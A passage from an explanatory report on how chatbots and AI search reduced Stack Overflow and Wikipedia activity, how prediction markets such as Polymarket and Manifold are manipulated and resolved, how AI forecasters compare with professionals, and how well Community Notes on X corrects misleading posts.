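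But strictness explains the slow decline much better than the fast one. Users had been closing questions quickly for years by November 2022, so it is hard to see why this would suddenly have made posts fall by a third in the next six months. Three of the four comparison sites belong to the same network as Stack Overflow and have a similar system of votes and closures.

Another explanation is that programmers had already asked most of the common questions. Karwin replies that duplicate questions should then have become more common in proportion to the decline, but they increased much less. This explanation, too, fits a gradual fall better than a sudden one.

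The later figures are harder to interpret because volunteer moderators went on strike in June 2023 over a policy that stopped them from using AI detectors to decide which posts to remove. More than 70% of Stack Overflow's moderators eventually joined. *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, a study based on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews, traces the strike to the company's growing habit of informing moderators of decisions instead of discussing them. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg therefore warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI. But the strike can't explain the 25% fall, because it began after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied.

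Programming forums on Reddit help test both explanations, because their users had ChatGPT too. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024) estimated that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release, but they found no comparable fall on Reddit. So access to a chatbot was not enough by itself to cause such a decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest that Reddit's social ties protected it. People go there to argue about tools and complain about their jobs as well as to solve problems, and a chatbot replaces only part of that. Stack Overflow had for years removed everything except questions with definite answers, which ChatGPT could supply.

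The most plausible account is that Stack Overflow's strictness made asking unpleasant, and many people put up with it until chatbots gave them an alternative. Reddit differs from Stack Overflow in too many ways for the comparison to show how much activity a friendlier Stack Overflow would have kept.

### Living off the archive

The company has done much better than its public site. Oh reports that annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT appeared, to $115 million, while the annual loss has shrunk from $84 million to $22 million, partly through layoffs. Most of the revenue comes from Stack Internal, the private edition for companies, which now includes an AI tool that draws on the public site's old questions and answers. Stack Overflow also licenses its data to AI developers.

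It has also tried to revive the public site. OpenAI lists staging areas, where users can improve a draft question before it appears on the main site, among the changes, along with AI Assist and the looser rules on opinions and closing. None of this has visibly slowed the decline. PPC Land counted 2,910 questions in January 2026, the month before the redesign opened to testers, and by September there were fewer than 1,000. But most askers had already left by then, so this is a poor test of whether the same changes would have kept them in 2022.

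Stack Overflow's readers have been more likely to stay than its askers. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2025), about 82% of respondents visited the site at least a few times a month, while 68% rarely or never asked, answered, voted or commented. These figures probably overstate use of the site, because people who had stopped visiting were less likely to see the survey.

AI companies trained their models on Stack Overflow, and the models then gave people less reason to add to it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues link this to what earlier researchers called the "paradox of re-use", in which a source becomes so useful elsewhere that fewer people visit it. They warn that a shortage of new public writing would make future models harder to train. They also expect the company with the most users to gain an advantage, since it could learn from private conversations that its competitors never see.

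Models have become much better at programming despite the shortage of new questions on Stack Overflow, which has mattered less than many people feared. Developers can train models on official documentation and source code, and models can also run programs and read the error messages.

The loss of public checking is harder to make up for, because a fix from an AI assistant stays in a private conversation, where other programmers can't correct it. Developers still seem to want this kind of check. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In the 2025 survey, though, 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it, and about 35% said they sometimes visited Stack Overflow because of a problem involving AI.

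### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia faces a milder version of the problem. Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results, often cite Wikipedia and may answer a reader's question before she clicks on anything. These summaries became standard for American users in May 2024 but did not reach the European Union in that form until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses these differences to compare visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and does the same with about 530,000 articles in French.

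In the German comparison, an average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before the change and 3,559 in the eight months from May, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to its German counterpart fell by 10.8%, so other causes, such as the season or the spread of chatbots, probably reduced visits in both languages. English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones 89.2%, so English articles did 5.45% worse than the German trend would predict (84.3 / 89.2 is about 94.5%). The French comparison gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

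If the whole drop came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 12% to 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because Google introduced the summaries in many other countries later in 2024. The method also works only if nothing else changed for English readers alone. If Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans did, the estimate of Google's effect would include part of the chatbots' effect.

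Google disputes the broader claim that its summaries take visitors away from websites. It argues that they make searching easier and send people to useful pages through their links. In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that the total number of clicks from search results to websites was fairly stable year to year. She may be right, but some sites could still have lost visitors while others gained them. Reddit may have gained, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which its communities received more comments after exposure to the summaries. There is also direct evidence that the summaries replace visits. In an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, described by PPC Land, clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8% when a summary appeared.

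The Wikimedia Foundation's own figure is larger but less informative about the cause. In 2025 it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, according to Greenberg's *Wikipedia Traffic Drops 8% Year-on-year as AI Dominates Search*. Briefly's *Wikipedia Reports Traffic Decline as A.I. Changes How Users Seek Information* explains that the Foundation had noticed an unusual surge of apparent readers that spring, many of whom turned out to be bots designed to look human. Better filters then revealed the decline. The 8% covers visits from everywhere, with no comparison group to separate the effect of AI from that of social media, which the Foundation also blames.

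### From fewer readers to fewer editors

The Wikimedia Foundation warns that fewer visits to Wikipedia may mean fewer volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. So far, there is little evidence that volunteering has declined as a result. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2025 study of recently created, popular Wikipedia articles. After ChatGPT's release, the articles most similar to its output lost more readers than the others, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker.

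Wikipedia will probably lose editors much more slowly than Stack Overflow lost askers, if it loses them at all. When someone takes a programming question to a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the site loses that question and the people who would have answered it have less to do. But most Wikipedia readers never edit, and its regular editors can improve an article without a reader asking them to.

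A loss of readers could reduce the number of active editors only slowly. Suppose a fifth of active editors leave each year and newcomers replace them all. If 8% fewer readers means 8% fewer newcomers, the number of active editors falls by only 1.6% in the first year, although it eventually falls by the full 8%. The first-year fall would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, so the number of newcomers who stay is a better early sign of trouble.

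## Prediction markets: experiments and incidents of manipulation

While Stack Overflow was running out of questions, prediction markets were growing fast. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that combined monthly trading on Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026. Trading on this scale can make cheating lucrative.

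A manipulator can target a prediction market's price, the event being bet on, or the market's resolution. Manipulators usually lose money by pushing the price, but influencing the event or the resolution can be profitable, and the worst recent incidents involve these two methods.

### Pushing the price

The first large field experiment on price manipulation took place on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency that they could turn into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi selected 817 of its markets. In each, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points, or leave it alone. Their bets carried no information, so an efficient market should have fully reversed the price changes.

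The pushes were cheap. In the usual case, Manifold's software holds a reserve of y "Yes" shares and n "No" shares, sets the price at n/(n + y), and keeps the product y × n constant. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. When a trader spends about 106 units of Manifold's currency on "Yes", the reserve changes to 1,106 "No" shares and 904 "Yes" shares, and the price rises to 55%. That trade would have cost about $1.06 at the exchange rate of the time. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than $2 to move.

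Their bets opened a gap of 10 points between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* reports that the gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone less than half of the change in two months.

Prices recovered more in busier markets: after a week, 33% of the push had disappeared in the half of the sample with more traders, compared with 17% in the other half. The figure was 47% where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, and 23% elsewhere. Traders who can look up a second opinion have less reason to trust the price. But neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the busier markets may have differed in other ways.

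Earlier studies had mostly found that prices recover quickly. When the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses, their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. But he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and regular racegoers probably agree on what the odds should look like. Rhode and Strumpf also found that manipulation faded quickly, but they placed only 15 bets on the 2000 American presidential election, and a small, lasting effect is easy to miss with so few bets. If Rasooly and Rozzi had used 15 markets instead of 817, the standard error of their 60-day estimate would have been about 10 points, nearly twice the effect they found.

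Their result applies best to small markets. When they bet, the average market in the sample had 27 traders, and the $2 limit excluded the deepest markets. Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, they moved prices by 4 points in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered only partly. They had six days of data for every market before Manifold suspended trading on most of them.

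### When people stop trusting the price

An accurate market price helps decision makers only if they trust it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) tested this with groups of eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true. Each trader knew one false state, and together the traders had enough information to identify the true one. The managers saw only the prices of completed trades, then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if they chose the right policy, lost 400 if they chose a wrong one, and gained 100 if they kept the status quo. A manager should therefore back a policy only if she is at least 62.5% sure it is right, since 0.625 × 400 − 0.375 × 400 = 100.

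In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who could earn 1,000 points if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. When everybody knew there were no manipulators, the highest price indicated the right answer more than 90% of the time. The highest price was at least as accurate when there were no manipulators but people had been told there was a 50% chance of some. The managers were still reluctant to follow it, and so missed out on 37% of what the policy could have earned.

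Manipulators also made prices less reliable, and the highest price was then right only 68% to 75% of the time. Managers who followed it every time would still have averaged 144 to 200 points, more than the 100 they could get by keeping the status quo. Instead they often ignored it or voted against it, and averaged less than 100. So someone who wants a company to disregard its own market may only need to spread a rumour that the market is rigged. But these were short games among strangers, and a manager who had watched the same market perform well for years might be less likely to abandon it.

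### Moving Bitcoin for ten seconds

In February 2026 Polymarket launched contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over a five-minute period, with a new one opening every five minutes, day and night. Each "Up" share paid $1 if Bitcoin ended the period at or above its starting price. Shareholders could also buy or sell Bitcoin itself, which gave them an unusual opportunity to influence the outcome.

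Suppose that with ten seconds left, Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price and "Up" shares cost 10 cents. A trader buys 20,000 of them for $2,000, then buys $2 million of Bitcoin at once, which may lift the price above its starting level. If it does, her shares pay $20,000. If she then sells the Bitcoin at a 0.03% loss, she loses $600 plus fees. Even if this works only one time in three, her shares will pay an average of about $6,700, against costs of $2,600 before fees.

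Dai and colleagues found signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Polymarket settled the contract using a price that the service Chainlink combined from many exchanges, but trading between exchanges keeps that price close to Binance's. After the contract launched, one-sided buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would be odd if real news had caused the movement.

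They then examined the 1,613 periods with the most lopsided final bursts, a tenth of the total. When the burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time. In ordinary periods, such favourites lost 1% of the time. In the suspicious periods, 821 wallets (blockchain accounts) made $8.2 million before fees. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and professional market makers lost the other $0.6 million.

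The upsets alone don't prove intent, because a large enough burst of trading against the favourite will often change a close result whatever its motive. The profits don't prove it either. Dai and colleagues counted a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspicious periods and made at least $2,000 in them. A group selected for its profits will show a profit, and since one trader's gain is another's loss, everyone else combined will show a loss. The 821 wallets roughly broke even in other periods, as manipulators would, but lucky traders would probably do the same.

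Hedging is another possible explanation, since market makers who have sold "Up" shares may buy Bitcoin to protect themselves. But they would have little to protect when the result is almost certain, and they would normally buy gradually as they sell the shares.

A change in the rules provided a better test. Bloomberg reported on the study in July 2026, and two weeks later Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used the average over 60 seconds, so moving the price in the last ten seconds had only a sixth as much effect. In the 79 days before the changes began, the final burst on Binance was still much larger when the bet was close to even, but in the 79 days after 14 August this difference disappeared. Luck can't explain why the bursts stopped following the incentive to manipulate. Profits in suspicious periods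 also fell from $7.4 million to $8,000 for the wallets that had profited most before the change, although lucky winners would also have done worse the second time.

Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one but was largely spared manipulation. One-sided trading on Binance rose by only about 7% at the contract's closing times, and Bitcoin's price did not reverse afterwards. Dai and colleagues explain that ordinary trading usually moves Bitcoin further from its starting price over a longer period, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result.

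This probably explains only part of the difference. Price movements typically grow with the square root of time, so a 15-minute movement is about 1.7 times as large as a five-minute one. That would make close finishes about 40% rarer, but the increase in trading was about 86% smaller for the 15-minute contract. The 15-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract launched, when fewer traders may have thought of the trick.

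Some traders may know about an event in advance or help to decide it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, far more often than their odds implied. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes new, anonymous accounts that made hundreds of thousands of dollars on well-timed bets about Iran. An official who can make the decision that wins the bet, like the Latchkey executive with "No" shares, is a greater danger than one who only trades on a secret, because trading on a secret makes the price more accurate.

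### Voting on what happened

UMA token holders settle Polymarket's disputed questions by voting, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to those on the winning side. This encourages people to vote with the majority they expect, which produces a correct answer only if they expect most others to vote truthfully. Alimohammadi and colleagues described the same pressure to conform among Community Notes raters.

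In 2025 Polymarket ran a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, the two sides had not reached an agreement, but the market resolved to "Yes" after one large UMA holder cast a substantial number of votes for it. Polymarket had already told voters that it was too early for a "Yes". It conceded that the outcome contradicted this clarification, but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure". A single holder could therefore help carry a vote against the platform's own reading of the question, though the votes alone don't prove that this holder had a bet or acted in bad faith.

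A year later, a clarification had the opposite effect. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor 2026, Barron's) describes a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. By 29 March, traders were mainly predicting the vote. The price of "Yes" climbed to 96.5 cents that day without any fresh news, apparently because someone with about 10% of the vote had announced a "Yes" vote in an online chat. Polymarket then clarified that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and "No" won.

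Voters often have bets on the questions they vote on. In a random sample of 50 votes, Devor found 36 in which at least one voter had an active bet on the question. In every case, the voter supported the side that would pay. A Wall Street Journal analysis, as summarised by Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. It found a voter with a stake in the outcome in only about one dispute in five, but in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

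Chance can't explain the gap between 72% in one analysis and about 20% in the other, because the 72% came from a sample of 50, which puts the true figure between roughly 58% and 83%. The two analyses may have covered different periods or matched voters to traders differently. Neither analysis establishes the motive, since someone who believes the answer is "Yes" may bet on "Yes" and then vote for it. A voter known as "Scout", whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to voting on questions he had bet on. He argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since the people who have studied a question most closely often have money on it, but they also have the most to gain from a wrong answer.

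Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the past year, and that voters who get the answer wrong lose tokens whatever bets they hold. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the conflicted votes had not changed any result. If he is right, the harm so far is smaller than the headlines suggest. But the penalty falls on whoever loses the vote, so it would not deter a group large enough to win. The 0.21% is also presumably a share of a total that includes many small, automatic contracts. Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports 230 contested contracts in April, with more than $1 billion in total trading, or over $4 million each on average.

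Some disputes are more about wording than facts. In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market disagreed about whether an interim deal with Iran met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). In another market, traders bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June, the company disclosed that it had sold some in the last days of May. Polymarket told voters not to count confirmation that came after the deadline, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). "No" traded at 89 cents while the vote was open, although nobody seriously doubted the sale.

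Other platforms avoid token votes. Kalshi's staff decide how its markets resolve, under rules that the company files with a federal regulator. Unhappy traders can hold Kalshi responsible, but the arrangement concentrates the power to decide in one company. On Hyperliquid, a newer cryptocurrency platform, the computers that run the network settle each contract automatically from a data source named in advance. That works for a share price, but not for a question that requires judgment, such as whether a peace is permanent.

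Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and said improvements are coming. The company's new American platform does not use UMA. AP's *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) describes a well-funded campaign to persuade Americans that this version is more disciplined. In May 2026, however, the international platform still handled the vast majority of Polymarket's trading. The switch to average prices protects contracts on Bitcoin's price, but not contracts on events whose outcome is disputed, such as a peace deal.

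### Why some markets survive

Regulators and politicians have closed some prediction markets that had plenty of willing traders. Intrade, the best-known prediction market of the 2000s, stopped serving Americans after a federal regulator sued it in 2012, and closed in 2013. The American government cancelled its Policy Analysis Market in 2003, before it opened, partly because critics feared that terrorists would trade on it to hide their real targets. Polymarket was shut out of the United States for four years but kept growing abroad. According to Chepkova, using UMA helped it argue that it was a decentralised system beyond the American regulator's reach. UMA may therefore have helped Polymarket survive, although it now leaves the market's verdicts open to conflicts of interest.

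Markets also need traders who are willing to lose. In the eight weeks that Dai and colleagues studied, about 243,000 wallets traded the five-minute Bitcoin contract, and ordinary traders lost about $10.8 million, a total that includes routine trading losses. Their losses pay the people who keep the market running. Hanson's scoring rule needs a sponsor to cover that cost, but Polymarket doesn't, as long as enough people enjoy betting. Sport and short-term prices suit this business because they constantly supply new questions.

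A forecast of next quarter's sales may be worth a lot to a company's management, but only a limited number of employees can trade in an internal market on it, and few would do so for fun. Hardly anyone needs to know whether Bitcoin will be higher in five minutes, yet people trade on that question. The most heavily traded markets therefore don't necessarily produce the most useful forecasts.

Prediction markets can attract users without paying them, though. Manifold had around 10,000 active users during the experiment, although they could only give their winnings to charity. Some cared about their ranking on the site. But even these users responded to financial incentives. When Manifold announced that it would cut the donation value of its currency by 90%, the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold in a week.

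### AI forecasters

A company that wants a forecast may soon have little reason to pay for a prediction market. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series.

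| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but the professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots made the forecast worse when most of them were weaker.

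Other comparisons also show that the gap has nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When the tournament ended in September, AI systems held the top two places.

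A few good bots may soon replace prediction markets for forecasting questions that depend on public information. A market could still be useful when someone knows something the bots can't read. An employee at Latchkey who has seen the draft announcement could move the price, while a bot searching the news would find nothing. But rewarding her may encourage leaks, and it works only if she trusts the market to resolve correctly.

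Bots could also make prices easier to manipulate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI forecaster anchored to market prices will move with the market even when there is no real news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but Rasooly and Rozzi provide some independent support. Like Smart and colleagues, they found in simulations that a manipulated price recovers more slowly when traders rely heavily on it. When traders relied on it completely, the price never recovered.

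Bots that form their estimates without seeing the price could have the opposite effect. Manifold's markets seemed to recover better when traders could check the same question on Metaculus, and good AI forecasts could provide a similar comparison for thousands of questions that no human forecaster has time to study. These forecasts would have to be independent of the market price, because a bot that copies a manipulated price only makes it look more credible.

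## Community Notes in use: accuracy, speed, coverage and attempts to sway it

Unlike a prediction market, which eventually resolves, a Community Note never gets an official ruling, so researchers who want to measure accuracy have to recruit experts to check the notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that in a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate.

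That is only about six errors, but COVID-19 is a favourable subject, because note writers can cite health agencies and large trials. Someone writing about a video filmed an hour ago has much less evidence to cite. Some of the notes' accuracy also comes from professional fact-checkers. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) cites research by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found that fact-checkers were the third most common reference in notes. Notes that linked to a fact-checker appeared about 90 minutes sooner on average. If platforms adopt notes and stop supporting fact-checkers, the notes may therefore get worse.

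### What a note does to a post

Measuring a note's effect on a post's spread is hard because reposts decline over time anyway. Researchers need to estimate how far reposts would have fallen without the note and compare that with the actual fall.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023, recording each post's metrics every five minutes. Only 6,757 of the posts received a note rated helpful. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way but never received a helpful note.

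Suppose the Latchkey post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears. Two comparison posts had 800 and 1,200 at the same stage, so their equally weighted average is also 1,000. If those two posts then gain 400 more reposts on average and the Latchkey post gains 220, the note's estimated effect is a 45% reduction in later reposts. The real calculation matched posts on up to 12 hours of views, replies, likes, reposts and other measures.

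Slaughter and colleagues found that in the 48 hours after a note appeared, it reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. Notes thus reduced endorsements of a post much more than views of it. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired posts that had notes with similar posts that did not, then compared the change in reposts between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if hourly reposts fell from 100 to 20 on posts with notes and from 100 to 50 on the others, the estimated effect of the notes would be a 60% reduction, because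 20 is 60% lower than 50. They estimated that notes reduced reposts by 61.2%. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth, and was weaker for political posts and posts from influential accounts.

This method assumes that both groups would have faded at the same pace without notes. They followed nearly the same path before the notes appeared, and the result held even when the researchers allowed for later differences twice as large as any earlier one. A harder problem for both studies is that raters had not approved the notes on the comparison posts, perhaps because some of those posts were true. Slaughter and colleagues partly addressed this by using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, which barely changed their results.

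The gap between 46.1% and 61.2% seems to come mostly from the different periods the studies covered. An earlier version of the second study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), put the effect at 24.5% in the first month and 70.5% after 21 months. Its estimates for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues covered were between 45.6% and 55.2%, so two quite different methods roughly agree about the same period.

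Notes also lead authors to delete posts. In the earlier version, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of the others. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a separate study with a smaller effect, in which authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note. But being corrected does not seem to change an author's habits much (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

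### Why a late note changes little

A note can only prevent reposts that have not happened yet. Its effect over the post's whole life is therefore

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction in those reposts

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced total reposts by 11.6%. Reposts made after a note appeared fell by 46.1%, which implies that only about a quarter of reposts were still to come when the typical note appeared (11.6 / 46.1). They also divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

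| Time until the note appeared | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Posts that get a quick note may differ from the rest in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. Posts in the slowest group gained more views and replies than their synthetic controls, possibly because a very late note reminds people of a post they had forgotten.

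Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while the average post with a note had received half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. If the reposts still to come halve every 6.25 hours, 13% of them remain after 18.1 hours, so even a note that stopped all further reposts would prevent only 13% of the total. Preventing 61.2% of the remaining reposts would reduce the total by 8%, which is close to the researchers' own median estimate of 10.1%. Their average estimate was 14.9%.

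Notes would reduce reposts far more if they appeared sooner. Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post.

In the year of data that de la Fuente and colleagues examined, notes still had a median delay of more than 15 hours. When Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the United States in 2024, notes took even longer, appearing after 46 hours on average and on only 10% of the widely shared falsehoods in a sample. After criticism of these delays, X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025.

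### The notes that never appear

In data that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues have updated to June 2026, 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 counted as helpful, 87.1% still needed more ratings, and 3.5% had been rejected by raters. The helpful share has generally fallen since May 2024.

These figures make coverage look slightly worse than it is. A post needs only one note but may attract several, some notes are written only to say that a post needs no correction, and others deserve to be rejected. Slaughter and colleagues counted posts instead of notes and found that 16.9% of posts with a proposed note received a helpful one.

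X has plenty of ratings overall, but they are spread very unevenly. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) counts about 184 million ratings on 2.2 million notes up to December 2025, or about 84 per note. Under the scoring formula described earlier, nine approving ratings split between opposing camps could be enough for a note to pass. Many notes get few ratings or none, and others get plenty from people who disagree.

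Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined this disagreement using all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025 and their 135 million ratings. They compared the algorithm's estimates of people's viewpoints with separate data on political ideology in 13 countries. The algorithm captured the main political divide across these countries, although Twitter had developed it with a small American pilot. The notes it selected had support from both sides.

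But the better it does this, the less it can correct posts that divide people. Suppose one false post claims that Latchkey drains phone batteries, and another claims that a political party burned its opponents' ballots. Both receive accurate notes. Raters of all kinds approve the battery note, but many of the party's opponents reject the ballot note because they believe the story or want others to. The party's supporters approve it, and the algorithm discounts their approval as partisan. The algorithm uses only the ratings, which can look the same for a true note that one side dislikes and for partisan spin.

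Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this on notes about the 2024 elections in the United States, the United Kingdom and France and the 2025 election in Germany. X showed these notes systematically less often than others. This alone doesn't prove that X withheld accurate notes, since election notes may contain more spin. However, de la Fuente and colleagues found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished.

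According to a rumour about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. County records and the Associated Press's explanation of its results feed contradicted this, and a federal prosecutor had looked into it and found nothing. Community Notes raters still could not agree, DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. She worries that readers will take "no consensus" to mean that the evidence was unclear.

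### False claims about the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the American midterm elections. It had collected X posts that spread such claims and found that only 13 carried a note, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the claims in posts that carried no note.

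The 93% figure is the share of posts that went unflagged, not the share of distinct claims. Posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods (85%) went unflagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP did not give the sample size. If the other 6.9% was 13 posts, there were about 188 in all. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the result doesn't establish how often X misses false posts in general. It also doesn't show whether the missing notes were written but failed to win agreement, or were never written.

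X did not respond to AFP's request for comment, but it answered a similar criticism in 2024, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74%, displayed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, replied that hundreds of notes had appeared on thousands of posts in the previous month and had been seen tens of millions of times (quoted in Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*). Both claims could be true, because the number of notes people saw doesn't measure how many misleading posts had none. X has sued the Center, a long-standing opponent of the company. The two organisations chose posts in different ways, so the rise from 74% to 93.1% doesn't show that notes got worse.

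X could show more political notes by requiring less agreement among raters, but de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that people trust the notes partly because so few of them cover controversial topics. In their analysis, about half of the notes rated helpful were on "soft news", such as culture and lifestyle. If they are right, requiring less agreement would correct more election rumours but also make some readers doubt the corrections.

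Many professional fact-checkers want volunteers to deal quickly with simple, low-stakes claims and professionals to investigate the difficult ones, according to *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, which is based on interviews with 29 of them. One interviewee called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Fact-checkers have an interest in keeping the investigative role for themselves, but the record on elections supports their view.

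### Attempts to sway the ratings

Requiring agreement protects X better against false notes than against the loss of true ones. A partisan group can get a false note published only by winning over people who usually disagree with it, but it may be able to hide a true note just by rejecting it. In the earlier two-rater example, losing one camp's approval would cut a note's quality from 0.8 to 0.3, below the threshold. The Shadow of Ezra campaign, in which a note lost its helpful status after an appeal to Telegram subscribers, fits this pattern.

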